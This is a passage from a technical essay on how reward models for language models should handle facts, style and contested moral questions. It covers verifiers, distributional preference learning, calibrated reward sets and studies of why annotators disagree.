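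The framework also changes how to interpret the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers. If the workers were supposed to extend the researchers' judgment, they did it badly, but if they were supposed to supply evidence, the low agreement means little until someone finds out who was right.

Coyne considers a misleading account of a design a more serious problem than an inefficient design. A company might select annotators who share its views on assisted dying, train a model on their choices, and then announce that the public had decided. The company would keep control while appearing to share responsibility with the public.

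### Which role for which question

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and building a separate process for each. The choice of role for annotators depends mainly on what would make an answer right.

| Question | His example | Role | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | No answer is correct, and the product belongs to the company |
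| Offensiveness | May it repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community | The community's standards decide what is offensive |
| Factual accuracy | Is its advice on a medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | An independent standard exists |
| Political controversy | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority | The decision needs democratic legitimacy |

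The entry for style departs furthest from current practice because it makes the taste of a broad crowd largely irrelevant. A company that wants a dry explanation of the sky may train annotators to prefer dry explanations, even if most people enjoy the joke. Coyne adds that annotators may know more than developers about what customers like, which is a reason for a company to ask them but does not oblige it to follow their advice.

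Assisted dying belongs in the last row, since reasonable people persistently disagree about it and no agreed standard settles it. Coyne's criteria allow either extension or authority for such questions. Authority gives the public a say in something that affects it. Extension leaves the company plainly responsible for what its model tells people, which has some value if nobody would be responsible otherwise. Coyne favours authority for decisions with a large public impact.

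### The 2020 election

Coyne's example of a political controversy, whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election, is a poor fit for authority. Biden won, and documents and court rulings establish this as firmly as a reference book establishes the maximum dose of paracetamol. Coyne is also inconsistent, because his table of recommendations acknowledges an objective fact, while his main text says that in political controversies like this one there seems to be either no such fact or reasonable disagreement about it.

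The best defence of Coyne is that he is asking whether the model should say who won the election, which is a separate question from who won. A society might reasonably want a say in how widely used chatbots handle its elections. But a model can also refuse to state a dose and send the user to a doctor, and Coyne does not put dosage to a public vote. The election differs mainly in that many people reject the established answer. If that were enough to make a factual question political, any sufficiently large group could make the safety of vaccines political by disputing it.

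Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *Living constitutions*, which describes a way for countries to write and revise the principles that govern their own language models. A principle would count as contested only if the disagreement over it survives informed deliberation, belongs to an identifiable part of the population and not just to individuals, and concerns values and not a factual dispute that evidence could settle. Anyone who wants a principle treated as contested would have to show that all three conditions hold. The question of who won a disputed election fails the third condition, but the question of whether a chatbot should discuss disputed elections might pass the test.

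Separating these two questions affects training. Suppose annotators compare three answers: one says that Biden won, one refuses, and one says that Trump won. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40 percent rank the refusal first, the false answer second and the true answer last. These rankings match the earlier example of three essays on assisted dying, so the Borda count puts the refusal first, with 0.7 against 0.6 for the true answer. If a fact-check removes the false answer before the vote, the true answer beats the refusal by 60 to 40. A sensible procedure would therefore use evidence to settle the fact and let the public decide, at most, whether the model should answer or refuse.

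### Cost, and conflicts between values

Coyne concedes that running several processes takes more computation than running one, and that at some point adding another is no longer worthwhile. But he argues that developers already devote a growing share of their computation to this stage of training, that some already separate helpfulness from harmlessness, and that annotations of individual aspects work better than overall ones. For the last claim he cites Ivison and colleagues, whose small gain came from asking separate questions, not from keeping the scores separate.

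Computation may also cost less than annotation. Random samples of the public and experts on drug doses are both harder to recruit than crowdworkers, and Coyne notes elsewhere that representative datasets are rare partly because annotation is expensive.

The other difficulty is that the separate processes can favour different answers. In the earlier pair on assisted dying, fact-checkers would prefer answer A for its correct date, while the company's style guide might favour the warmer answer B. Coyne first replies, as supporters of separate scores do, that a single reward already contains such a trade-off. He then suggests applying the framework again to ask whether the developers, the evidence or the public should settle the conflict.

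Under this second reply, someone must still choose who resolves the conflict, and in practice that choice ultimately falls to the developer. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has the same difficulty, because a process has no authority until its founders set it up and so cannot authorise them. They don't think this makes participation pointless, but they want founders to state who designed the process and by what mandate.

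### Verifiers as a separate source of reward

For some factual questions, a developer can replace annotators with a verifier, which checks an answer against a reference answer or a test. It might compare a final number with the known solution, or run code to see whether it works. The policy earns its reward by passing the check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

With a verifier, the reward no longer depends on how many people notice a mistake. When two annotators in five preferred the eight-gram answer, the policy with β = 0.1 gave the safe dose 58 times as often as the eight-gram dose. A verifier that awards 1 for four grams and 0 for eight raises that ratio to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, under the same assumptions. The developer sets the gap between the two rewards, and a widespread misconception among annotators cannot reverse it, though an error in the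 reference answer can.

Checking an answer can itself take judgment. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, examined 168 cases in which a rule-based program and the language model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. The answers were expressions such as matrices and equations, which people can write in many equivalent forms. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94 percent of these cases. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, developers may also want to reward the style or length of a mathematical answer, and then they must again weigh accuracy against taste.

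### A reward system in two halves

Some developers now build this division into training. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 10-billion-parameter model for text and images whose reward system uses one part for tasks with checkable answers and another for everything else.

In the checkable half, the model's reward on tasks such as locating an object in a picture depends on how close its answer is to the true position. For most other questions, a large language model compares the answer with a reference answer. It recognises equivalent formulas and penalises correct results reached by faulty reasoning. StepFun admitted a question only if this verifier gave the same verdict in four independent passes. It then had an early version of its model attempt each question 24 times, and dropped those the model always or never solved, because the model learns little from them.

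The other half has no reference answers. A reward model compares each answer with one from a stronger model, reasons about the two, and gives a score. Separate penalties discourage the policy from replying in the wrong language or sounding more certain than it should. An answer that contains an invented citation gets no reward.

Training began with 600 rounds on checkable tasks, followed by 300 rounds on open-ended prompts selected because nobody could check them. Another 500 rounds used checkable tasks again, to teach the model to combine several attempts at a problem.

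StepFun sorts whole prompts, but a single answer can raise several kinds of question. An essay on assisted dying would go to the open-ended half, where the citation penalty could catch an invented reference to the Dutch law but would not check for a wrong date. Scoring in that half would also have to cover the essay's tone and the side it takes. StepFun calls this stage learning from human feedback, but a stronger model writes the answers used as the standard. In Coyne's terms, that is closest to extension, with the developers' chosen model standing in for the developers.

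### Broad and deep judgments

A reward model can also change how it judges to suit the question. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one called Mix-GRM, which writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them. This work is separate from the study of diverging preferences described earlier.

They first split ordinary critiques from a language model into units, each containing a principle, a judgment and a verdict. For preference questions, they merged several independent critiques and removed duplicates to make broad critiques that covered many principles. For questions of correctness, they built deep critiques, in which the model solved the problem itself and then judged the answers against its solution, using at most about three principles.

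An 8-billion-parameter model was first trained on 9,000 such examples. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on 21,000 comparisons, with a reward whenever its verdict matched the recorded label. The table shows its percentage accuracy on five benchmarks, alongside that of versions trained on other critiques.

| Critiques used in training | Preference, before reinforcement learning | Correctness, before | Preference, after | Correctness, after |
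|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Broad for preference, deep for correctness | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, each style of critique helped on its own kind of question and hurt on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each kind of question needs its own way of reasoning, but the last two columns support this only for correctness. A model trained on broad critiques alone stayed 7 points behind Mix-GRM there, so solving the problem first matters for those questions. On preference questions, the model trained on deep critiques alone had caught up with the broad one.

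Mix-GRM also learned when to use each style. It matched style to question 73 percent of the time after the first training stage and 95 percent after the second, although the second stage rewarded only the final verdict. Supporters of pooling can also cite this result, since a single network selected the procedure based on its input.

Mix-GRM averaged 79.4 on the five benchmarks, compared with 76.5 for an earlier Skywork model that gives a single score. The comparison leaves out the newer Skywork-Reward-V2, whose standard 8B version scored above 77 on both halves of PPE, one of the five benchmarks. Mix-GRM scored 64.8 on PPE. Unless the two teams measured very differently, better data improved the single-score model more than a second style of reasoning improved Mix-GRM. When Zhang and colleagues used Mix-GRM to choose training pairs for another model, the results were only slightly better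 than with the best rival judge, at 12.1 against 12.0 on following instructions and 46.4 against 45.9 on mathematics.

Aggarwal and colleagues instead use one reasoning model to judge everything. They first train a language model to judge answers to problems with known solutions, then use it to compare several answers at a time while training the policy. They report better results than with single-score reward models or rule-based verifiers, both on mathematics and physics and on instructions that no program can check. If a judge can work out the right standard by reasoning, factual questions may not need a separate procedure.

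### Separating taste from moral questions

At most, these systems separate facts from everything else, leaving taste and politics together. One of Mix-GRM's preference questions asks, in Japanese, whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One answer was in English and the other in Japanese, and the broad critique correctly picked the Japanese one, partly because it matched the user's language. Matching the user's language is a sound reason to prefer an answer, but it has nothing to do with the political question. Another system, described in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), groups helpfulness, honesty and even truthfulness under "human values", which it treats as one domain without checkable answers, and trains a single Bradley-Terry model on all three.

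*Apertus* (2025), the report on Switzerland's open language model, describes a different division. The developers had a language model sort prompts by whether the answer depends on ideology. This produced 380,537 standard prompts and 72,698 controversial ones, and the sorting agreed with human labels 73 percent of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2 then scored answers to the standard prompts, while another language model rated answers to the controversial ones against a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values. Moral and political questions therefore had their own procedure, but a request for a poem about a goldfish and a question about a paracetamol dose would both go to the same pooled reward model.

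The next version comes closest to a three-way split. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage in which verifiers reward correct answers in mathematics, code and similar tasks. The second stage trains the policy on preferences about general quality. In the third, a judge model reads the charter and suggests how an answer could follow it more closely, and the policy learns to give such answers without seeing the suggestion.

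The 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.3 for following the charter after the first stage, 56.8 after the second and 66.7 after the third. More than two thirds of the improvement came from the second stage, general preference training, before the charter stage began. One likely reason is that the charter also asks for clear, accurate and courteous answers, so a model can score better without handling value conflicts any differently.

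The three stages only roughly correspond to facts, taste and morals. The second stage covers truthfulness whenever no program can check it. The third uses 8,354 safety prompts, which worked better than prompts from PRISM, a set that includes some controversial topics. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests from the safety prompts without getting much practice with questions like assisted dying. Xu and colleagues left the third stage out of the 70-billion-parameter release because it appeared to make the model worse at mathematics. They later traced the problem to a configuration error, and the corrected stage added only 2.4 points to the charter score.

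None of these systems gives the public authority in Coyne's sense. The *Apertus* developers wrote the charter before asking 163 Swiss residents about it. Excluding neutral answers, 97 percent of responses favoured the principles. This is useful evidence about what people accept, but people who agree that a chatbot should handle value conflicts openly may still disagree about which essay on assisted dying does so. Beltoft and colleagues distinguish consulting people from giving them power over the outcome, and ask developers to say which they are doing. The Swiss team plans to open the charter to wider participation, but participants would have authority only if the team committed in advance to adopting changes it would not have chosen.

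## The case for one model that records disagreement

Sorting prompts by kind, as the *Apertus* project did, sends some of them to the wrong procedure. Supporters of a fourth view would instead keep every comparison in one model and replace the single score for each answer with a spread of possible scores. An essay for legalising assisted dying might get some very high scores and some very low ones, while a dull, inoffensive essay would get middling scores throughout. The model learns from people's choices which answers divide them, so nobody has to label a comparison as factual, stylistic or contested.

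### Divided pairs get clear margins

In principle, a Bradley-Terry model already records disagreement, since a margin near zero predicts an even split. In the study of diverging preferences that supplied the necklace example, Zhang and colleagues tested whether trained models behave this way. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with only the majority's choice for each pair and once with every annotator's label. They then tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

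For MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed, the model trained on majority choices predicted on average that 79 percent of people would prefer the answer it scored higher. Training on every label lowered that figure to 67 percent. But it also lowered the figure for pairs that most annotators called a tie, from 66 to 58 percent, so the model had become less confident in general. With either kind of training, the margins for pairs that divided annotators were close to those for pairs on which they agreed.

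A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings had the same problem. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 for divided pairs and 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a small margin identifies strongly divided pairs. They used the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random pair that isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model trained on every label scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. Language models used as judges do no better at identifying divided pairs. One picked a winner in 74 percent of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73 percent of its agreed ones.

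The likelihood is only part of the reason a single reward model records disagreement poorly. If each pair had unlimited votes, the fitted reward margins would match the vote splits. But with about 10,000 pairs and a few votes on each, the network has to predict the split from the text, and it probably learns what annotators usually like before it learns where they disagree. Even a perfect fit would not distinguish indifference from strong opposing views, because both can split the votes evenly.

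### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context, such as an annotator's identity or criterion. The mean-and-variance version has two outputs for each answer, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe a bell curve of possible utilities. The model predicts that an annotator will prefer $A$ to $B$ with the probability that a random draw from $A$'s curve exceeds one from $B$'s. When an annotator chooses $A$, the loss is

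$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If $A$'s mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 percent of people will choose $A$. If both are 2, it predicts 64 percent. A choice of $B$ then costs 1.02 instead of 2.54, so training widens the curves where choices conflict.

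A single comparison can't show which of its two answers divides people, so the model has to infer this from how each answer compares with others. Suppose two essays on assisted dying both have a mean score of 0, and each is compared with a weak essay with a mean of −1 and a strong essay with a mean of 1. The weak and strong essays both have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Essay | Standard deviation | Beats the weak essay | Beats the strong essay |
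|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| One-sided | 2 | 69% | 31% |

Surprisingly often, the one-sided essay loses to the weak essay, because its opponents prefer almost anything else, and beats the strong one, because its supporters love it. Both essays win half their comparisons overall, so a Bradley-Terry model, whose rewards follow the Borda count, would give them the same score.

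A bell curve has one peak, which suits a population of two camps badly. The categorical version instead fixes $n$ evenly spaced utilities $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ and learns how much probability each answer places on each. Its loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid A)\, p(u_j \mid B)\, w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is greater than $u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. A one-sided essay can now have half its probability at the top of the scale and half at the bottom.

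To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers adapt a familiar statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}$$

The numerator measures how much the average utility varies from answer to answer. The second term of the denominator is the average spread in utility within a single answer, which the model attributes to hidden context. If the two are equal, $r^2$ is 0.5. A value near 1 means the text of the answers accounts for nearly all the variation in utility.

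### The 2023 test on HH-RLHF

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in 2023, with models far weaker than today's. Annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the models' inputs did not include the criterion. One part of the test used pairs of a harmful and a safe answer, and the other measured how often a model agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful.

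| Training data | Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and variance, scored by a low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
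| Both | Categorical, scored by a low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the two criteria produced a compromise that ranked the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. The mean-and-variance model detected the conflict without any labels for it. Its $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets. Because the two versions give such different values for the helpfulness data, $r^2$ is better for comparing datasets under one version than for estimating how much hidden context a dataset contains.

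When answers were scored by their means, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary pooled model did, so recording the conflict did not help by itself. The improvement came from scoring each answer by its 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1 percent of its distribution falls below. For a normal distribution, this is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a harmful but helpful answer with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 scores −2.0, while a safe refusal with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 1.7.

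Using a low quantile as the reward comes close to giving a veto to whoever likes an answer least. This is attractive for safety, and many people would accept it for assisted dying, where it favours the even-handed essay. But it doesn't help the students in the earlier example who need to hear about the Pell Grant. The paragraph about the grant makes the answer slightly worse for most users, so its low quantile is negative and an answer without it scores higher. Developers who record the whole spread still have to choose how to turn it into a reward.

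### Learning from ties and strong preferences

Zhang and colleagues built a distributional model that uses more of what annotators report. They also give each answer a mean and a variance, but they model the difference between two answers as

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

An annotator who dislikes one of two similar answers will probably dislike the other, and the correlation $\rho$ captures this. Its value during training comes from the share of annotators who declared a tie. A difference between the two answers within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the share that annotators gave.

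These labels distinguish cases that a forced choice would merge. For example, if the answers within each of two pairs have equal means, a forced choice would split evenly in both pairs.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

In the first pair people barely care, while in the second nearly half of them care a lot and pull in opposite directions.

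The researchers flag a pair as divided when its distributions are wide and their means are close. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict how annotators' ratings of an answer will spread over the five-point scale. It flags answers likely to get both the lowest and the highest rating. The detection columns give the AUROC for strongly divided pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
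|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The reported 0.16 gain in detection is the difference between 0.458 and 0.615 on MultiPref, and the classifier's lead over Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2 is about as large. The mean-and-variance model achieved this without losing accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.65 is modest, since a detector at that level ranks a divided pair below an undivided one about a third of the time.

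### What fixes the width of the spread

The 2023 loss has a mathematical weakness that may explain some of its poor results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the curves' absolute widths. Because no comparison spans two prompts, the multiplier could also differ from prompt to prompt, and only the shared network links their scales. A standard deviation of 4 for an essay on assisted dying and 1 for an answer about paracetamol would therefore not prove that people are more divided about the essay.

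Fixed cut-offs like those of Zhang and colleagues remove the freedom to rescale. Fang and colleagues use two thresholds for the quality of a single answer, in effect labelling it bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that the answer exceeds the lower threshold $\tau_1$ and the higher threshold $\tau_2$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

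With thresholds at −1 and 1, an answer that clears the lower one 84 percent of the time and the higher one 16 percent of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If it clears them 60 and 40 percent of the time, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, the plain mean-and-variance model scored 73.2 percent on RewardBench, close to Bradley-Terry's 71.7. Adding threshold labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the score to 80.4. But on the human votes in PPE, the same model scored 58.2 percent, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3. The competing methods received no threshold labels, so some of the improvement on RewardBench may come from a stronger model's judgment of each answer rather than a better estimate of the spread. One model's judgment of an answer is also weak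 evidence of how people would divide over it.

### Spreads with several peaks

The newest design, described in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), uses a small network to refine a random number step by step into a score, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form whatever clusters fit the training data instead of following the bell curve assumed by earlier designs.

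For 28 percent of the HelpSteer2 answers that several people rated for helpfulness, the ratings formed separate clusters. The diffusion model produced separate clusters for 38 percent of the answers on which people nearly agreed, 56 percent of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63 percent of those with both low and high ratings. The rate rises with disagreement, as it should, but 38 percent is a high false positive rate for answers on which people nearly agreed.

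The spread is more useful for deciding when to distrust the model. When the researchers dropped the 30 percent of decisions where the leading candidates' scores overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points on PPE's correctness tasks and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB. Penalising answers with a wide spread, without dropping any decisions, raised accuracy by less than half a point. The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across several benchmarks, against 62.3 for ArmoRM, which uses the same training data. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that gives each answer a single score averaged 76.9, so data again mattered more than design.

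### A set of reward functions that votes like the population

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, record disagreement in a different way. (This is separate from the survey of social choice whose first author is also Halpern.) Instead of one function that gives each answer a spread, they train several reward functions that each give a single score. Each function has a weight and votes for the answer it scores higher. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the essay for legalisation, then functions with 60 percent of the weight should prefer it too. Writing $\hat p$ for the functions' vote share and $p$ for the annotators', the set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

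$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(x,A,B) - p(x,A,B))^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of answers.

A set containing every annotator's reward function would be perfectly calibrated, but far too large to use. A small sample can come close. If $k$ functions come from randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five functions are therefore typically within about 10 percentage points of the true split, however many annotators there are. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and show that developers can discard functions that reflect extreme views and lose only a limited amount of calibration. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable even for a single prompt.

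Nobody can observe an annotator's full reward function, so the researchers build the set one model at a time. They fit the first to the annotators' vote shares and each later one to the error that remains, readjusting the weights as they go. On four datasets, two to four models matched the held-out splits better than any single reward function could, and the gains tapered off at around six.

That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because they count a single function as voting entirely for one answer, which gives it a squared error of at least 0.16 on a pair that splits 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.41 would predict the same split. The main difference is in training policies. A single reward usually produces a policy that strongly favours the majority's answer, whereas developers can train a separate policy on each function in a calibrated set. They can then show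 users several answers, match a policy to a user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight, but they have to train and store several policies to do so.

A calibrated set also does not show which views go together. Suppose annotators split evenly on assisted dying and evenly on capital punishment. The votes would match a set in which one function supports both and the other opposes both. They would also match a set in which one function supports only assisted dying and the other supports only capital punishment. Perhaps only one of these sets resembles real people. Halpern and colleagues add that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than calibration on highly contested issues, which rules out calibration for many of the questions that most obviously divide people.

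### Why people split

A developer should correct or outvote annotators who misread a label. If annotators want different things, she might instead offer more than one answer or ask users what they prefer. She can't tell which of these to do from a wide spread in their judgments.

In the HelpSteer2 ratings, disagreement about facts can look similar to disagreement about taste or values. Wang, He and their coauthors found that 24.3 percent of answers had both low and high ratings for helpfulness, and 24.2 percent had both for correctness. Their model's output had separate clusters for 63 percent of the answers with split helpfulness ratings and 62 percent of those with split correctness ratings. Correctness in HelpSteer2 includes completeness, which is partly a matter of judgment, but a two-peaked distribution does not prove that a question is one of taste or values.

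Suppose two annotators in five misread a label and prefer the answer recommending eight grams of paracetamol. Under pairwise calibration, reward functions that also prefer that answer get 40 percent of the weight. Picking policies at random by weight could then recommend that dose to two users in five. Removing outlier functions would not reliably prevent this, because a function can prefer the wrong dose and still match most people's preferences on nearly everything else.

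Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can tell from anonymous forced choices alone why people split. An even split could come from a population in which everyone chooses at random each time, from two groups with fixed and opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. The last case is probably common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect no underlying preference.

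Asking for slightly more information separates the three. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference. Repeating a question, as in the earlier example of hurried and opinionated annotators, reveals how stable the choices are:

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different annotators disagree, $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator contradicts herself when asked twice, and $\tau$ measures how much of the variation persists from one occasion to the next. MultiPref offers ties, but its four judgments of each pair come from four different people. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with an option to abstain. No developer could afford that for every prompt, so a model would have to carry what it learned from a small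 sample over to similar questions.

Linking one annotator's choices across different prompts is cheaper. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that pairing each comparison with another by the same person makes it possible to correct approximately towards what people want on average. It also shows that, when a policy is trained directly on comparisons, the only losses guaranteed to find the best policy ignore every pair on which types of annotator disagree, even with a label from every type. To use those pairs as well, a developer has to train separate reward models.

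An annotator who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time she is asked, so her mistake will look as stable as a conviction about assisted dying. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors caused by things like sloppiness or misunderstood instructions from genuine variation that developers should preserve. A sincere misconception has neither of those causes, but nobody would want to preserve it.

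Information about annotators' backgrounds only partly helps to distinguish errors from real disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) describes a statistical model that uses this information to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. But anonymous datasets lack this information, and a misconception common in one group would look like a systematic disagreement.

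A spread can still show developers which prompts and answers to review. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers their method flags before deploying a model. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by their classifier's divisiveness scores for the answers, and read the top 50. For 21 of these prompts, some answers complied with the request and others refused, and another 8 prompts were ambiguous. A developer could handle the first group with a policy on refusals and the second by having the model ask what the user meant, but the classifier's high scores didn't distinguish between the two groups.

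## Can comparisons be sorted into factual, stylistic and moral?

A developer who wants to fact-check answers about paracetamol but put assisted dying to a public vote must first decide which procedure each comparison needs. The training file doesn't record whether each choice was based on facts, style or morals, so someone has to work that out.

### Why annotators split

In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues did this for pairs that had divided annotators. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. That covered about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. If each answer must have at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, the figures are 11 percent for MultiPref and 15 percent for HelpSteer2, which makes HelpSteer2 the more divided dataset.

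The researchers read 100 randomly chosen divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of divided pairs where each cause contributed to the division.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20 | 22 |
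| Style | Verbosity | The gold or silver necklace, in 356 words or 53 | 38 | 44 |
| Style | Format | Two kinds of hot pot, as a list or under headings | 20 | 32 |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | A recipe for beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14 | 22 |
| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, at two technical levels | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16 | 0 |
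| Refusals | Capabilities | A garbled sum that one answer declined to work out | 4 | 4 |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5 | 4 |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20 | 0 |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts, broken output | A question about an algorithm in number theory | 14 | 24 |

Each column adds up to just over 160, so the average divided pair had about 1.6 causes. In HelpSteer2, the four style causes alone add up to 108, so some pairs differed in at least two matters of style. A pair that contains an error may therefore also differ in length, and a developer who must give it one label will lose part of the explanation.

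The classes also match the three kinds of comparison only loosely. Style fits well and errors fit fairly well, but an underspecified prompt belongs to none of the three. The garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", counts as a refusal although it has a right answer, 20. Most of the other refusals raise the limited moral question of whether and how a model should respond to a request. No cause on the list covers two annotators who hold opposite views on something like assisted dying. Perhaps few prompts raised such questions, or the answers avoided taking sides.

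Disagreements about safety appeared in 16 percent of MultiPref's divided pairs and in none of HelpSteer2's. The amount of moral disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on which prompts its makers chose, and some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's deliberately provocative harmlessness data. The absence of safety disagreements in HelpSteer2 therefore doesn't show that its annotators agreed about safety.

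Three of the researchers then applied the finished list separately to 50 new pairs from each dataset. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and counted a match only if two people gave exactly the same set of causes. κ was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. If chance alone would produce a match on one pair in ten, a κ of 0.59 means identical sets for about 63 percent of pairs. A second measure, which gives credit for partly matching sets, was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. This agreement is respectable for a difficult judgment, but hired annotators would probably agree less, because these researchers had written the categories themselves.

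A developer can't use the percentages to work out how many comparisons in a dataset are factual, because the researchers classified only pairs on which annotators disagreed. If all four annotators miss the same mistake, they agree, and the pair is left out. A pair is also left out when all four prefer the shorter answer, though that comparison is just as stylistic as one that divides them.

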